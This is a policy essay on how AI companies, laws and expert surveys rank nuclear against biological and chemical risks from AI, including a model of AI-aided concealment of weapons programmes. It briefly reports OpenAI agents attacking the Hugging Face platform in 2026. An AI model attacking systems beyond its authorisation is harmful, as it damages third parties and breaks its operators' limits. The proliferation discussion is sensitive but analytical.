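Most people rely on lists of dangers from AI companies, lawmakers or expert panels instead of working through the expected-harm formula themselves. Many of these lists include biological and chemical weapons but leave out nuclear ones, and readers can easily take the omission as a finding that AI adds little to nuclear risk.

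A list of AI dangers may leave out nuclear weapons because the people who drew it up judged the risk low. They may also have left the subject to governments because governments hold the secret knowledge, or had no way to test for the risk. Only the first reason is evidence about the size of the danger. Suppose a company expects one danger to cause 1,000 deaths a year and another to cause 5,000, but can test its models only for the smaller one. If it lists only the dangers it can test for, it will leave out the larger one.

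### Why OpenAI moved nuclear risk

Large AI companies usually publish a safety framework that sets out capability thresholds and the protections they promise at each threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, had four "Tracked Risk Categories" and a scale from "low" to "critical" for each. One category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, so nuclear weapons had the same formal status as biological ones.

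On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved "Nuclear and Radiological" to a new list of Research Categories. The three Tracked Categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to measure tracked capabilities before each major release and to have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. For Research Categories, it promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests and share summaries "where feasible".

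To be tracked, a danger must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable path.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the relevant ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
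- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody could realistically prevent it once it has begun.

A danger that fails any one criterion stays off OpenAI's tracked list. OpenAI does not say which criteria nuclear weapons fail, but its explanation suggests that the main problem is measurability. It writes that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, so nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". OpenAI also mentions physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. These barriers are reasons to think that AI adds less, and they are relevant to whether the danger is plausible or new.

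OpenAI therefore made the move partly because of its judgement about the risk and partly because, as it admits, it can't test for that risk, but it does not say how much each reason counted. It expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and plans to study them first. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear and radiological requests, and it did not decide that nuclear harm is minor.

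The two lists also cover different actors. The "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns a novice making a known weapon. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The nuclear category covers AI that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat without anyone detecting it, a description that could fit a state programme. It therefore includes the actors most likely to gain from AI, but OpenAI has no threshold for judging when a model has become capable of this.

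OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in the same Tracked Category, but says in a footnote that it will prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could be more severe. The category can therefore be rated "High" on biological tests alone. OpenAI ranks biology above chemistry because of the potential harm, which is a different reason from those it gives for nuclear weapons.

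Cybersecurity concerns led OpenAI to begin reconsidering the framework in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* both reported that a revision was under way. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Its post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, deals with containing, monitoring and safeguarding models. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework since April 2025 or to have changed the status of nuclear risk.

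### How Anthropic's thresholds narrowed

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, set thresholds for all CBRN weapons together. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). This threshold was unusual because it applied to states and included nuclear weapons. It was closer than a threshold for novices to the case in which AI might add most to nuclear risk.

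The policy's wording was broader than the company's practice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections against help with CBRN weapons. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that the evaluations and safeguards initially concentrated on biological weapons because of the potential consequences. Anthropic's later post on the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the same standard of protection as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons".

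Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, defines them. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the change.

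A model can cross a threshold without posing a high risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but that, with its safeguards, the remaining catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". CB-1 describes what a model can do for a user, which is only part of the expected-harm formula. A model from another company could have a lower rating and still be more dangerous if its safeguards were weak.

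Anthropic's version history does not explain why the new thresholds leave out nuclear weapons. Most likely, the company leaves their assessment to the government. It said in the Claude Opus 4 system card that it ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only general results. It also still runs the nuclear classifier it built with that agency. But Anthropic has not publicly given this as the reason for the change, so the new thresholds are not evidence that it judged nuclear risk to be low. Nuclear weapons are also absent from the August report's three threat models (misaligned AI, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons), but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that these are not an exhaustive list.

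The change leaves a gap. A model that greatly helped a state to design a nuclear weapon could have crossed the threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025, but it would cross neither CB-1 nor CB-2.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind instead broadened its thresholds. Its first framework, in May 2024, had thresholds for biology but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had chosen the areas where its early research suggested powerful models were most likely to pose risks, which amounts to judging that the other weapons mattered less. In February 2025, it replaced the biological thresholds with one for CBRN weapons as a whole.

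| Date | Developer | Weapons its thresholds cover |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | All CBRN |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Biological |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | All CBRN |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | All CBRN |
| February 2025 | Meta | Biological and chemical |
| February 2025 | Amazon | All CBRN |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological are for research only |
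| August 2025 | xAI | Weapons of mass destruction in general |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Chemical and biological |

Google DeepMind added nuclear weapons to its safety framework only two months before OpenAI moved them out of its tracked categories. The public evidence on nuclear uplift changed little in those two months and did not favour either decision. The difference is therefore better evidence of how each company organises its work than of what AI can do for a bomb programme.

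Developers also don't always test for every kind of weapon their frameworks name. xAI's framework refers to weapons of mass destruction, but the benchmarks it lists for dangerous knowledge cover only biology, chemistry and computer security. Amazon is an exception, because Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked there at the time of their study, tested help with all four kinds of weapon. Meta's thresholds range from known weapons in the hands of people with little skill to novel biological weapons in the hands of experts. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's criteria for choosing dangers, and the two companies' criteria are similar.

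Gupta and colleagues find that the thresholds in developers' frameworks largely concern whether expert-level instruction would let non-experts reliably make and use a weapon. Nuclear weapons will nearly always look safe by that standard, because a non-expert has almost no chance of getting fissile material. The frameworks are a reasonable guide to how much AI helps novices, but a company that asked only about novices could rank nuclear weapons last without considering whether AI could help a state build them.

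Ratings from different companies are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of how companies report their chemical and biological tests that found no model report met all of the review's standard criteria. If readers can't check how two companies reached a "High" rating for biology, they are even less able to tell whether one company's "High" for biology means more danger than another's lack of a nuclear rating.

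### Laws that list every weapon

Lawmakers have generally grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law applies where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so it partly accounts for what they could do without the model, as any estimate of uplift must.

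The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists CBRN as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also names the four types of weapon together. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

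None of these texts ranks the weapons. Lawmakers wanted to decide which dangers a company must assess, and CBRN was a familiar label that left no obvious gaps. Its use in a statute does not show that anyone found AI useful for making nuclear weapons. The laws also leave companies to set most of the detailed thresholds.

A company can therefore accept the whole legal category and still have thresholds for only part of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the California and EU rules, is an example. It lists CBRN attacks and accidents as a systemic risk and divides models into three tiers:

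| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers little more than public information, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| 3 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a novel biological agent, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |

No tier mentions nuclear weapons. A model that gave a state's engineers valuable help with a nuclear bomb would not fit tier 2, and it would fit tier 3 only if the bomb counted as a new threat. OpenAI repeats its earlier reasons for leaving nuclear weapons out, that the knowledge is classified and the physical barriers are high, and says it will keep developing threat models with national security officials. The company is open about the gap, but the heading "CBRN" above the tiers could lead a hurried reader to believe that it grades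 its models for all four kinds of weapon.

The two OpenAI frameworks also set very different thresholds for severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any incident with more than 50 deaths. Halabja would meet both thresholds, but most recorded chemical attacks killed too few people to meet the higher one, and the Tokyo subway attack, with at least 13 deaths, would meet neither on deaths alone. The choice of threshold therefore affects where chemical weapons rank. A high one gives more weight to dangers with a very large worst case, such as contagious agents and nuclear weapons, and leaves out most chemical attacks, even though they are more frequent.

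### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific survey of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on malicious use has a section called "Biological and chemical risks" but none on nuclear weapons.

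Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed this edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That explains why it drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Nuclear weapons are also absent, although a leading model that helped someone build one would clearly fit the definition. Bengio and colleagues give no separate reason for this omission in their statement of scope.

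Bengio and colleagues' report may give nuclear weapons less attention because it synthesises existing research, and hardly any research on AI and nuclear weapons is public. Lackner and Kara say that AI specialists have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because progress seems to require nuclear expertise and access to classified information. If they are right, the gap sustains itself, because researchers avoid a subject that is hard to study, reviewers then find little to review, and readers conclude from the reviews that the subject is unimportant. Lackner and Kara think the subject is easier to study than it looks, because researchers can examine how AI might help someone steal nuclear material without discussing how a weapon works.

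The report focuses on general-purpose AI, so a simulation tool that a government trained on its own secret weapons data would fall largely outside its scope. Yet a latent nuclear state might gain more from such a tool than from any chatbot. Even a thorough nuclear section might therefore have missed this case, which is the one outsiders know least about.

### Surveys that give probabilities

Numerical estimates avoid some of these problems because experts have to commit to a particular event and period. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the best-known survey on AI and biological risk, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

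The median expert put this chance at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent when respondents assumed that an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models well and governments required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

If the chance of such an epidemic stays at 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 3 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it is about 14 percent. Going from the lower rate to the higher one also implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. The true figure would be higher because some epidemics would kill far more.

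The 1.5 percent forecast may not be the current risk, even though a model had already met the survey's condition by the time the institute published the results. A conditional forecast reflects everything the respondent thinks would be true if the condition were met, not only the effect of the model. Most experts had not expected a model to do so well until after 2030, so they may have been imagining a world in which AI had advanced in many other ways too. A high test score may also be a weaker sign of danger than the respondents assumed, because novices who used mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial did not clearly outperform novices without them.

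The survey is still useful evidence that experts thought AI could raise biological risk several times over and expected safeguards to reverse most of the increase. It provides no basis for ranking biological weapons above nuclear ones, because its questions did not cover nuclear weapons.

In 2024, the same institute published a nuclear survey in which 110 experts and 41 experienced forecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among forecasters. Spread evenly over about 20 years, 5 percent is roughly 0.25 percent a year.

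| | Epidemic survey | Nuclear survey |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-caused epidemic | Use of nuclear weapons |
| Deaths | More than 100,000 | More than 10 million |
| Median expert, per year | 0.3% without the AI advance | About 0.25% |
| With the AI advance | 1.5% | No comparable estimate |

The yearly chances are almost the same, but the nuclear event is at least 100 times as deadly. On these figures, nuclear weapons look like the greater danger before accounting for AI. However, the nuclear estimate includes war between countries that already have the weapons, which probably accounts for much of it. It does not give separate figures for new nuclear states or terrorists, or for how much AI would change the risk. The surveys also used different panels, and specialists may tend to give higher estimates for the danger they study.

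No published survey appears to have asked nuclear specialists for the yearly chance of a new nuclear state, or of a terrorist bomb, with and without AI. The closest substitute is Bajema and Zarka's survey for the Pentagon, which covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but asked for ratings of AI's effect rather than probabilities. A phrase such as "modest help" has to be converted into a number before it can be used in the expected-harm formula.

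A 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar came closer to a fair comparison of the weapons, because it asked the same people about each one over the same period. Lugar asked 85 security specialists how likely a major attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was roughly 30 percent for each of the three weapons, with nuclear slightly the lowest. In the following decade there was a major chemical attack, at Ghouta, but no nuclear or major biological one. That outcome neither confirms nor refutes estimates of 30 percent. Repeating the survey with one question about a world with AI and another about a world without it would test the usual ranking more directly than any of the frameworks or laws.

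## Testing the arguments that nuclear risk is underrated

Some researchers think the usual ranking gives too little weight to nuclear weapons. They mostly accept that obtaining fissile material is the limiting step, but doubt that it will hold back states and thieves as well in future as it has so far. There is little systematic research on either side, although the subject has begun to attract attention. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 on what AI may do to nuclear and biological weapons.

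### Hiding a weapons programme

Allison and Herzog make the most detailed case that AI will help states hide nuclear programmes. General models' skills in mathematics, coding and science could help weapons engineers, even though no company has a commercial reason to build an AI tool for a secret bomb programme.

One argument that nuclear risk is underrated uses the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hedge, hide and sprint. A state that hedges builds up civilian nuclear technology without deciding whether to build a weapon. One that hides works on a weapon in secret, and one that sprints builds as fast as it can without much concern for who notices. States that now hedge might start hiding if they thought they could avoid detection. Better concealment could therefore increase both the number of secret programmes and each one's chance of escaping discovery.

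Allison and Herzog built a model to explore this. They give concealment a score, P, and detection a score, D. In 2025 P is 20 and D is 50, to reflect the common view that detection is well ahead. The scores have no units, and only the gap between them matters. P then follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises quickly at first and levels off below a ceiling of 120:

**P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))**

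Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g sets the pace of progress. D rises in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. The chance of detection depends on the gap:

**Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))**

A simpler equation earlier in the article has the opposite sign, which would make programmes easier to detect as concealment improved. In the version above, detection is almost certain at the start, when P is 30 points behind. The probability falls to 98 percent when P is 10 points behind, 55 percent when the scores are level and 12 percent when P is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10 percent, since any programme might leave some clue.

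Finally, Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years, and add up those that nobody detects:

**Undetected attempts per year = 0.05 × (1 − chance of detection)**

They run the model at three speeds of AI progress. For each speed, the table shows when P passes D, which follows from the equations, and how many undetected attempts they expect in ten years.

| AI progress | P at first doubles every | P passes D after | Undetected attempts | With a large investment in detection | If states become bolder | With both |
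|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | Almost 0 | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| Medium | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected number of 0.17 undetected programmes in the decade means about a 16 percent chance of at least one. For 0.40 the chance is 33 percent, and for 1.44 it is 76 percent. The large investment raises D to 82 within six years. In the version with bolder states, the rate of attempts can rise to up to four times its starting level once P is far enough ahead.

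### What drives the model's results

Detection goes from nearly certain to very unlikely as P moves from a few points below D to a few points above it, so hardly any risk accrues before P passes D. After that, about 90 percent of attempts go undetected, and risk accrues at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. In the fast case, P leads for 8.9 of the ten years, which gives a total risk of 8.9 × 0.045 = 0.40. In the slow case, it leads for 3.7 years, which gives 0.17. Even if P led for all ten years, the total could not exceed 0.45 unless states also became bolder.

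The answer therefore depends mostly on how many states start secret programmes and on when concealment overtakes detection. Allison and Herzog suppose that about ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting one, which implies about 0.05 new programmes a year. They compare this with the two programmes known to have begun in secret after 1991, or about 0.06 a year, but that count leaves out any programme that was never discovered.

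Politics could change the number of attempts as much as AI changes the crossing date. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has warned that as many as 20 states could start developing nuclear weapons, according to tportal's *Svijet na rubu nuklearne utrke*. In October 2026 he told the UN General Assembly of worrying reports that unnamed countries were talking about acquiring them, according to Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026). If the attempt rate doubled to 0.1 a year, the slow case would rise from 0.17 to 0.34, most of the way to the fast case, even if AI progressed no faster.

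The crossing date is even less certain, because nobody has measured concealment. Allison and Herzog base the slow pace on the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images. They base the medium pace partly on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, and the fast pace on evidence that some AI capabilities double every seven months. But a model can become twice as good at writing software without making a plant twice as hard to find.

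The ceiling on P matters too. Allison and Herzog test ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above detection, so concealment eventually overtakes detection in every version unless detection is upgraded further. With a ceiling of 45, it never would, and the risk would stay close to zero.

These assumptions also explain why investment in detection seems to work much better in the slow case than in the fast one. In the slow case, it removes almost all the risk, but only because the count stops after ten years, about four months before P would overtake D. In the fast case, it delays the point at which P overtakes D by about four months, which makes little difference by itself. But if states also respond to the size of P's lead, the investment discourages some of them by keeping that lead smaller, and the expected number falls from 1.44 to 0.90.

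Under Allison and Herzog's equation, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would lower the yearly risk after the crossing by only about 6 percent, from 0.045 to 0.0425. This doesn't fit their claim that the change would halve the risk when AI progress is fast.

D also never falls in the model, although inspectors can lose access. They still had almost no access in Iran in September 2026, according to NTV's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* (2026). If lost access in several countries lowered D by 10 points throughout the decade, P would overtake D after 4.8 years in the slow case, and the expected number of undetected attempts would rise from 0.17 to about 0.24. The model's starting point may also be too optimistic, since several past programmes stayed hidden for many years.

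Allison and Herzog call their model a heuristic, meaning an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. It is useful for showing that if concealment improves steadily while detection improves only after a crisis, an early upgrade to detection can do more good than a larger one that comes later.

The model can't give the chance of a new nuclear state, because an undetected attempt may still fail for technical reasons and the model has no factor for that. It also doesn't measure uplift, because even the slow case includes some AI progress and Allison and Herzog did not run a version without any. The gap of 0.23 between the slow and fast cases is the effect of faster progress, and P also covers other technologies, such as 3D printing.

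### Whether states can absorb new technology

The main reply to Allison and Herzog concerns technical success, which their model leaves out. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that states struggle to absorb new technology, so its net effect on proliferation is likely to be small. A state has to get the technology, put it to use and fit it into its existing programme while other governments try to stop it. The states that most want outside help are often the least able to use it. A weapons programme is a large organisation built around particular methods, and changing one of them can disrupt the rest.

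Montgomery's main example is the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a less clear case of technology spreading the bomb than it first seems. Khan stole plans for enrichment centrifuges from the European company Urenco. The plans were incomplete, Urenco had abandoned the design, and Khan lacked the designers' know-how. Pakistan lost time by changing its own plans to use his. Montgomery cites an estimate that the eventual Pakistani design took six years, compared with an average of two for home-grown programmes of another type.

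Libya and Iran later bought centrifuge technology with the same problems from Khan. His network also made its customers easier to find, because they all needed the same parts. American and British intelligence knew about shipments to Libya by 2000, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory to a ship, where officials seized it. North Korea did better because it learned to make the parts itself. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

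Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed nuclear programmes overall. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows what Iran or Libya would have built without Khan. But the Khan case is good evidence that a state can have a design and still be unable to use it. AI may be able to provide some of the troubleshooting help that neither Khan's plans nor the written protocols at Stepnogorsk could provide.

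Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's examples involve specialised hardware, whereas people almost everywhere already use AI. A government would therefore find skilled users at home, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. This answers only part of the objection, because a state also needs people who can run an enrichment plant, which is far harder than using a chatbot well.

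The two sides disagree partly because they have different states in mind. Montgomery's argument is most convincing for a country like Libya, which lacked the engineers and industry that a latent state already has. Montgomery himself attributes the restraint of Japan, Sweden and several other countries partly to a lack of motive, and AI's technical limits would not stop such countries from developing a motive.

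Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, takes a similar view to Montgomery's. According to Global Security Review, he thinks AI will not help states develop nuclear weapons that they could not develop without it. Even if he is right, AI could help a capable state finish sooner or with fewer people.

Montgomery also expects governments to respond to new dangers, as they did when they tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. He thinks these responses tend to restore roughly the previous balance. The slow growth in the number of nuclear-armed states supports this view. But Iraq's programme and Khan's network had each run for a decade or more before governments responded, and a faster programme would leave them less time to act.

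### Smaller plants and printed parts

A programme would be easier to hide if its plants were smaller or it bought less equipment abroad. Such worries began with 3D printing, in which a machine builds an object in layers from a digital file. Carnegie Endowment (2019) cites an earlier study's warning that new technology like this could help states move towards a bomb "with greater secrecy, speed, and ease". Allison and Herzog add that AI and 3D printing together might let a state make parts that export controls now stop it from buying.

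Montgomery doubts that printing will make much difference. Printers are slow, have trouble with large parts and leave some finishing to be done by hand, and engineers know less about how printed parts will behave than about conventional ones. Printing also does not hide a plant once it is running, because printed centrifuges give off as much heat as ordinary ones. Heat probably helped analysts identify a secret enrichment site in North Korea. Orders for special metal powders could also alert governments, as orders for metal tubes have done.

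He found no evidence that 3D printing had made the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons more likely, though the study he cited dates from 2017. He thought the technology was more likely to help states that already have nuclear weapons improve their arsenals.

The dissenters' argument about plant size is stronger. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report on NTI's interviews with 32 experts. They note that enrichment has become cheaper and less energy-intensive, which also leaves fewer signs for outsiders to notice. One expert pointed out that fuelling a large power reactor for a year takes many times as much enrichment work as making a bomb. A secret plant can therefore be much smaller than a commercial one.

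Enrichment has become more efficient, so inspectors can't count on finding something the size of a commercial plant. This is not yet evidence about AI, because the efficiency gains began long before useful language models existed. Only a further reduction in plant size that engineers could not have achieved without AI would count as uplift.

The Stimson Center says 3D printing could also help inspectors, because it can leave detailed digital records of what a factory has made. But a state would be unlikely to show inspectors the records of a secret workshop. AI has also had mixed results in finding hidden programmes. Montgomery cites attempts to use machine learning to identify proliferation activity in news articles, and some of these attempts missed risks that were already known.

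### Theft and sabotage at nuclear sites

A group that can't make fissile material might try to steal it. On 30 January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published the most direct assessment of AI's effect on this danger. At its 2025 workshops with VCDNP, experts on AI and on nuclear security examined how AI might help people attack civilian nuclear sites. They did not cover weapon design or the risks of using AI inside nuclear plants.

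The two outcomes they repeatedly named as the most serious were the theft of material in a form and quantity that could be used in a nuclear device, and sabotage that releases enough radiation to cause severe harm. Sabotage does not give anyone a nuclear weapon, so this comparison excludes it, along with radiological devices. An assessment of nuclear risk as a whole would have to include sabotage.

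The Forum's main finding, which supports the usual ranking, is that physical barriers and mature security arrangements "substantially mitigate" the risks AI poses to nuclear materials and sites. The Forum contrasts this with biology and computer security. Nuclear sites have several independent layers of protection ("defence in depth"), so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The sites also protect the most sensitive material most heavily (a "graded approach"). Sensors should detect an intruder, and barriers should delay them long enough for guards to arrive.

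These defences also depend partly on keeping information from attackers, and the Forum is more worried about this. It describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. A model might piece together public information that reveals a weakness at a site, or help attackers test and improve a plan. It might also write convincing false messages to deceive staff or find employees willing to help. The nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations, which carried less risk when people had to request many of the documents and read them by hand.

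Using AI to deceive or recruit staff may be the most worrying of these possibilities, because employees can already get past some of the barriers. Shaw and colleagues describe how someone could use data from phones and social media to identify people with nuclear security duties and send each of them a tailored message to deceive or extort them. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI makes such approaches more successful at nuclear sites.

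The Forum stresses that its list of abilities is preliminary. AI companies lack realistic information about threats and weak points, so they struggle to design tests or decide what result would be alarming. It is also unclear whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should add any new protections. Because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, the Forum suggests that testing site security may be more useful than testing AI models. It plans to work with governments and other organisations on shared attack scenarios, tests that need no classified information, and better ways to exchange information.

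The update reports expert discussions rather than experiments. It fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that AI gave novices no meaningful help with getting fissile material, but their trial did not cover skilled criminals or nuclear site workers.

The earlier worked example suggests that AI would have to make theft of fissile material far easier to change the ranking for groups. The example gave a group seeking a bomb a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material. If AI raised this to 1 in 1,000, and also helped with the knowledge steps as before, it would add about 50 expected deaths per attempt, assuming the bomb kills 140,000 people. The lower of the earlier estimates for a group seeking a contagious virus was about 2,400. To match that, AI would have to raise the chance of getting fissile material to about 1 in 20, nearly 500 times the original figure. The inputs are invented, but faster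 planning alone seems very unlikely to have an effect that large.

### AI that lowers the material barrier itself

Future AI might also make fissile material easier to produce. Several experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could make enrichment more accessible. AI might pass on know-how that people now learn only through experience, or help researchers rule out dead ends. It might also find new methods that work on a small scale and are harder to detect. Wider access to enrichment could also make it harder for nuclear forensics to trace the material in a bomb.

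The same experts stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and they don't estimate how likely any of this is. Their report is good evidence that well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but not that it will happen soon.

Robots are the main reason to think that future AI could affect nuclear proliferation more than today's AI does. A language model can explain a task, but people still have to carry it out. If AI could direct robots to build and run an unfamiliar plant, a state would need fewer skilled workers, and Montgomery's point about tacit knowledge would be much weaker.

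Physical limits would remain, because even the best-designed plant has to process a certain amount of uranium, which takes energy and equipment. Allison and Herzog accept this, and therefore accept a limit on how well enrichment can be concealed. But past improvements have cut the energy and money that enrichment takes, so these physical limits don't guarantee that it will stay as hard as it is now. AI could make enrichment easier by finding a better method than specialists have found in decades of well-funded work, but it seems more likely to help less experienced states reach the standard that others have already achieved.

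Allison and Herzog also raise a more speculative possibility, that AI might help countries with nuclear weapons develop a pure-fusion warhead. Today's thermonuclear weapons need a fission explosion to start the fusion, and a weapon that worked without one would need no fissile material. Nobody is known to have built one, and a state without nuclear experience would be among the least likely to do it first.

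A robotic system that could run an unfamiliar enrichment plant could probably also do much of the work in a biological laboratory, which is smaller and uses equipment that is easier to buy. Progress in robotics could therefore raise both risks without changing their ranking. For non-state groups, biological weapons would probably still rank well above nuclear weapons, since even an automated enrichment plant needs uranium, buildings and a lot of money. For states, the two are much closer, and even moderate help with producing fissile material could change the order.

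### What would show the dissenters right

If investigators found a secret programme that had gone much further than earlier ones with fewer staff and smaller plants, and its records showed that the engineers had relied on AI, that would be strong evidence that nuclear risk is underrated. A rise in the number of discovered programmes would be weaker evidence, because better detection could also explain it. Finding no programmes would not settle the question, because several states might be hiding theirs.

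Governments could get evidence sooner by running a classified trial. They could give teams of experienced engineers a difficult industrial problem that resembles part of a weapons programme but is harmless in itself, and let only half the teams use AI. If the teams with AI needed half the time or half the people, Montgomery's claim that states struggle to absorb such tools would look much weaker. A similar trial with engineers from outside the nuclear industry would test whether AI can supply experience that a state lacks.

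Some nuclear sites already hold exercises in which a mock attack force tests the guards, and these could help show whether AI makes theft easier. Organisers could let some teams plan with AI and others without it, then compare how far they got. The details would have to stay secret, but governments could still publish whether AI made a clear difference. A series of real thefts that investigators traced to AI-assisted planning would be stronger evidence, but it might come too late to prevent the loss of material.

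Evidence that AI is lowering the material barrier might appear first in civilian industry. One sign would be a small, inexperienced company using AI and robots to build and run a complex processing plant that would once have needed hundreds of specialists. Another would be a sudden fall in the size or cost of commercial enrichment plants, whose operators have a strong incentive to adopt cheaper methods. An unexplained fall should prompt governments to reconsider how much protection the difficulty of making fissile material still gives.

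## Separating the spread of nuclear weapons from the risk of nuclear war

The ranking that puts nuclear weapons last compares how much AI helps someone acquire a weapon. But nine states already have nuclear weapons, and AI could make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone build another bomb. It could do this by causing strategic instability, in which these states become more likely to use their weapons through fear, error or haste.

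**AI's effect on nuclear danger = added harm from new possessors + added harm from states that already have the weapons.**

A low ranking for proliferation covers only AI's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. AI could still have a large effect on the risk of nuclear war, even if it had no effect on their spread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear survey, the median expert's estimate implies roughly a 0.25 percent chance a year that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI raised that chance by a tenth. This would add at least 2,500 expected deaths a year. If such a war killed 100 million people, the figure would be 25,000, about twice what Righetti's scenario attributes to AI help with engineered viruses. AI might instead lower the risk of nuclear war.

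The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* lists four ways AI could destabilise relations between nuclear-armed states: its use in command systems, better surveillance of hidden weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

### Faster warnings and less time to think

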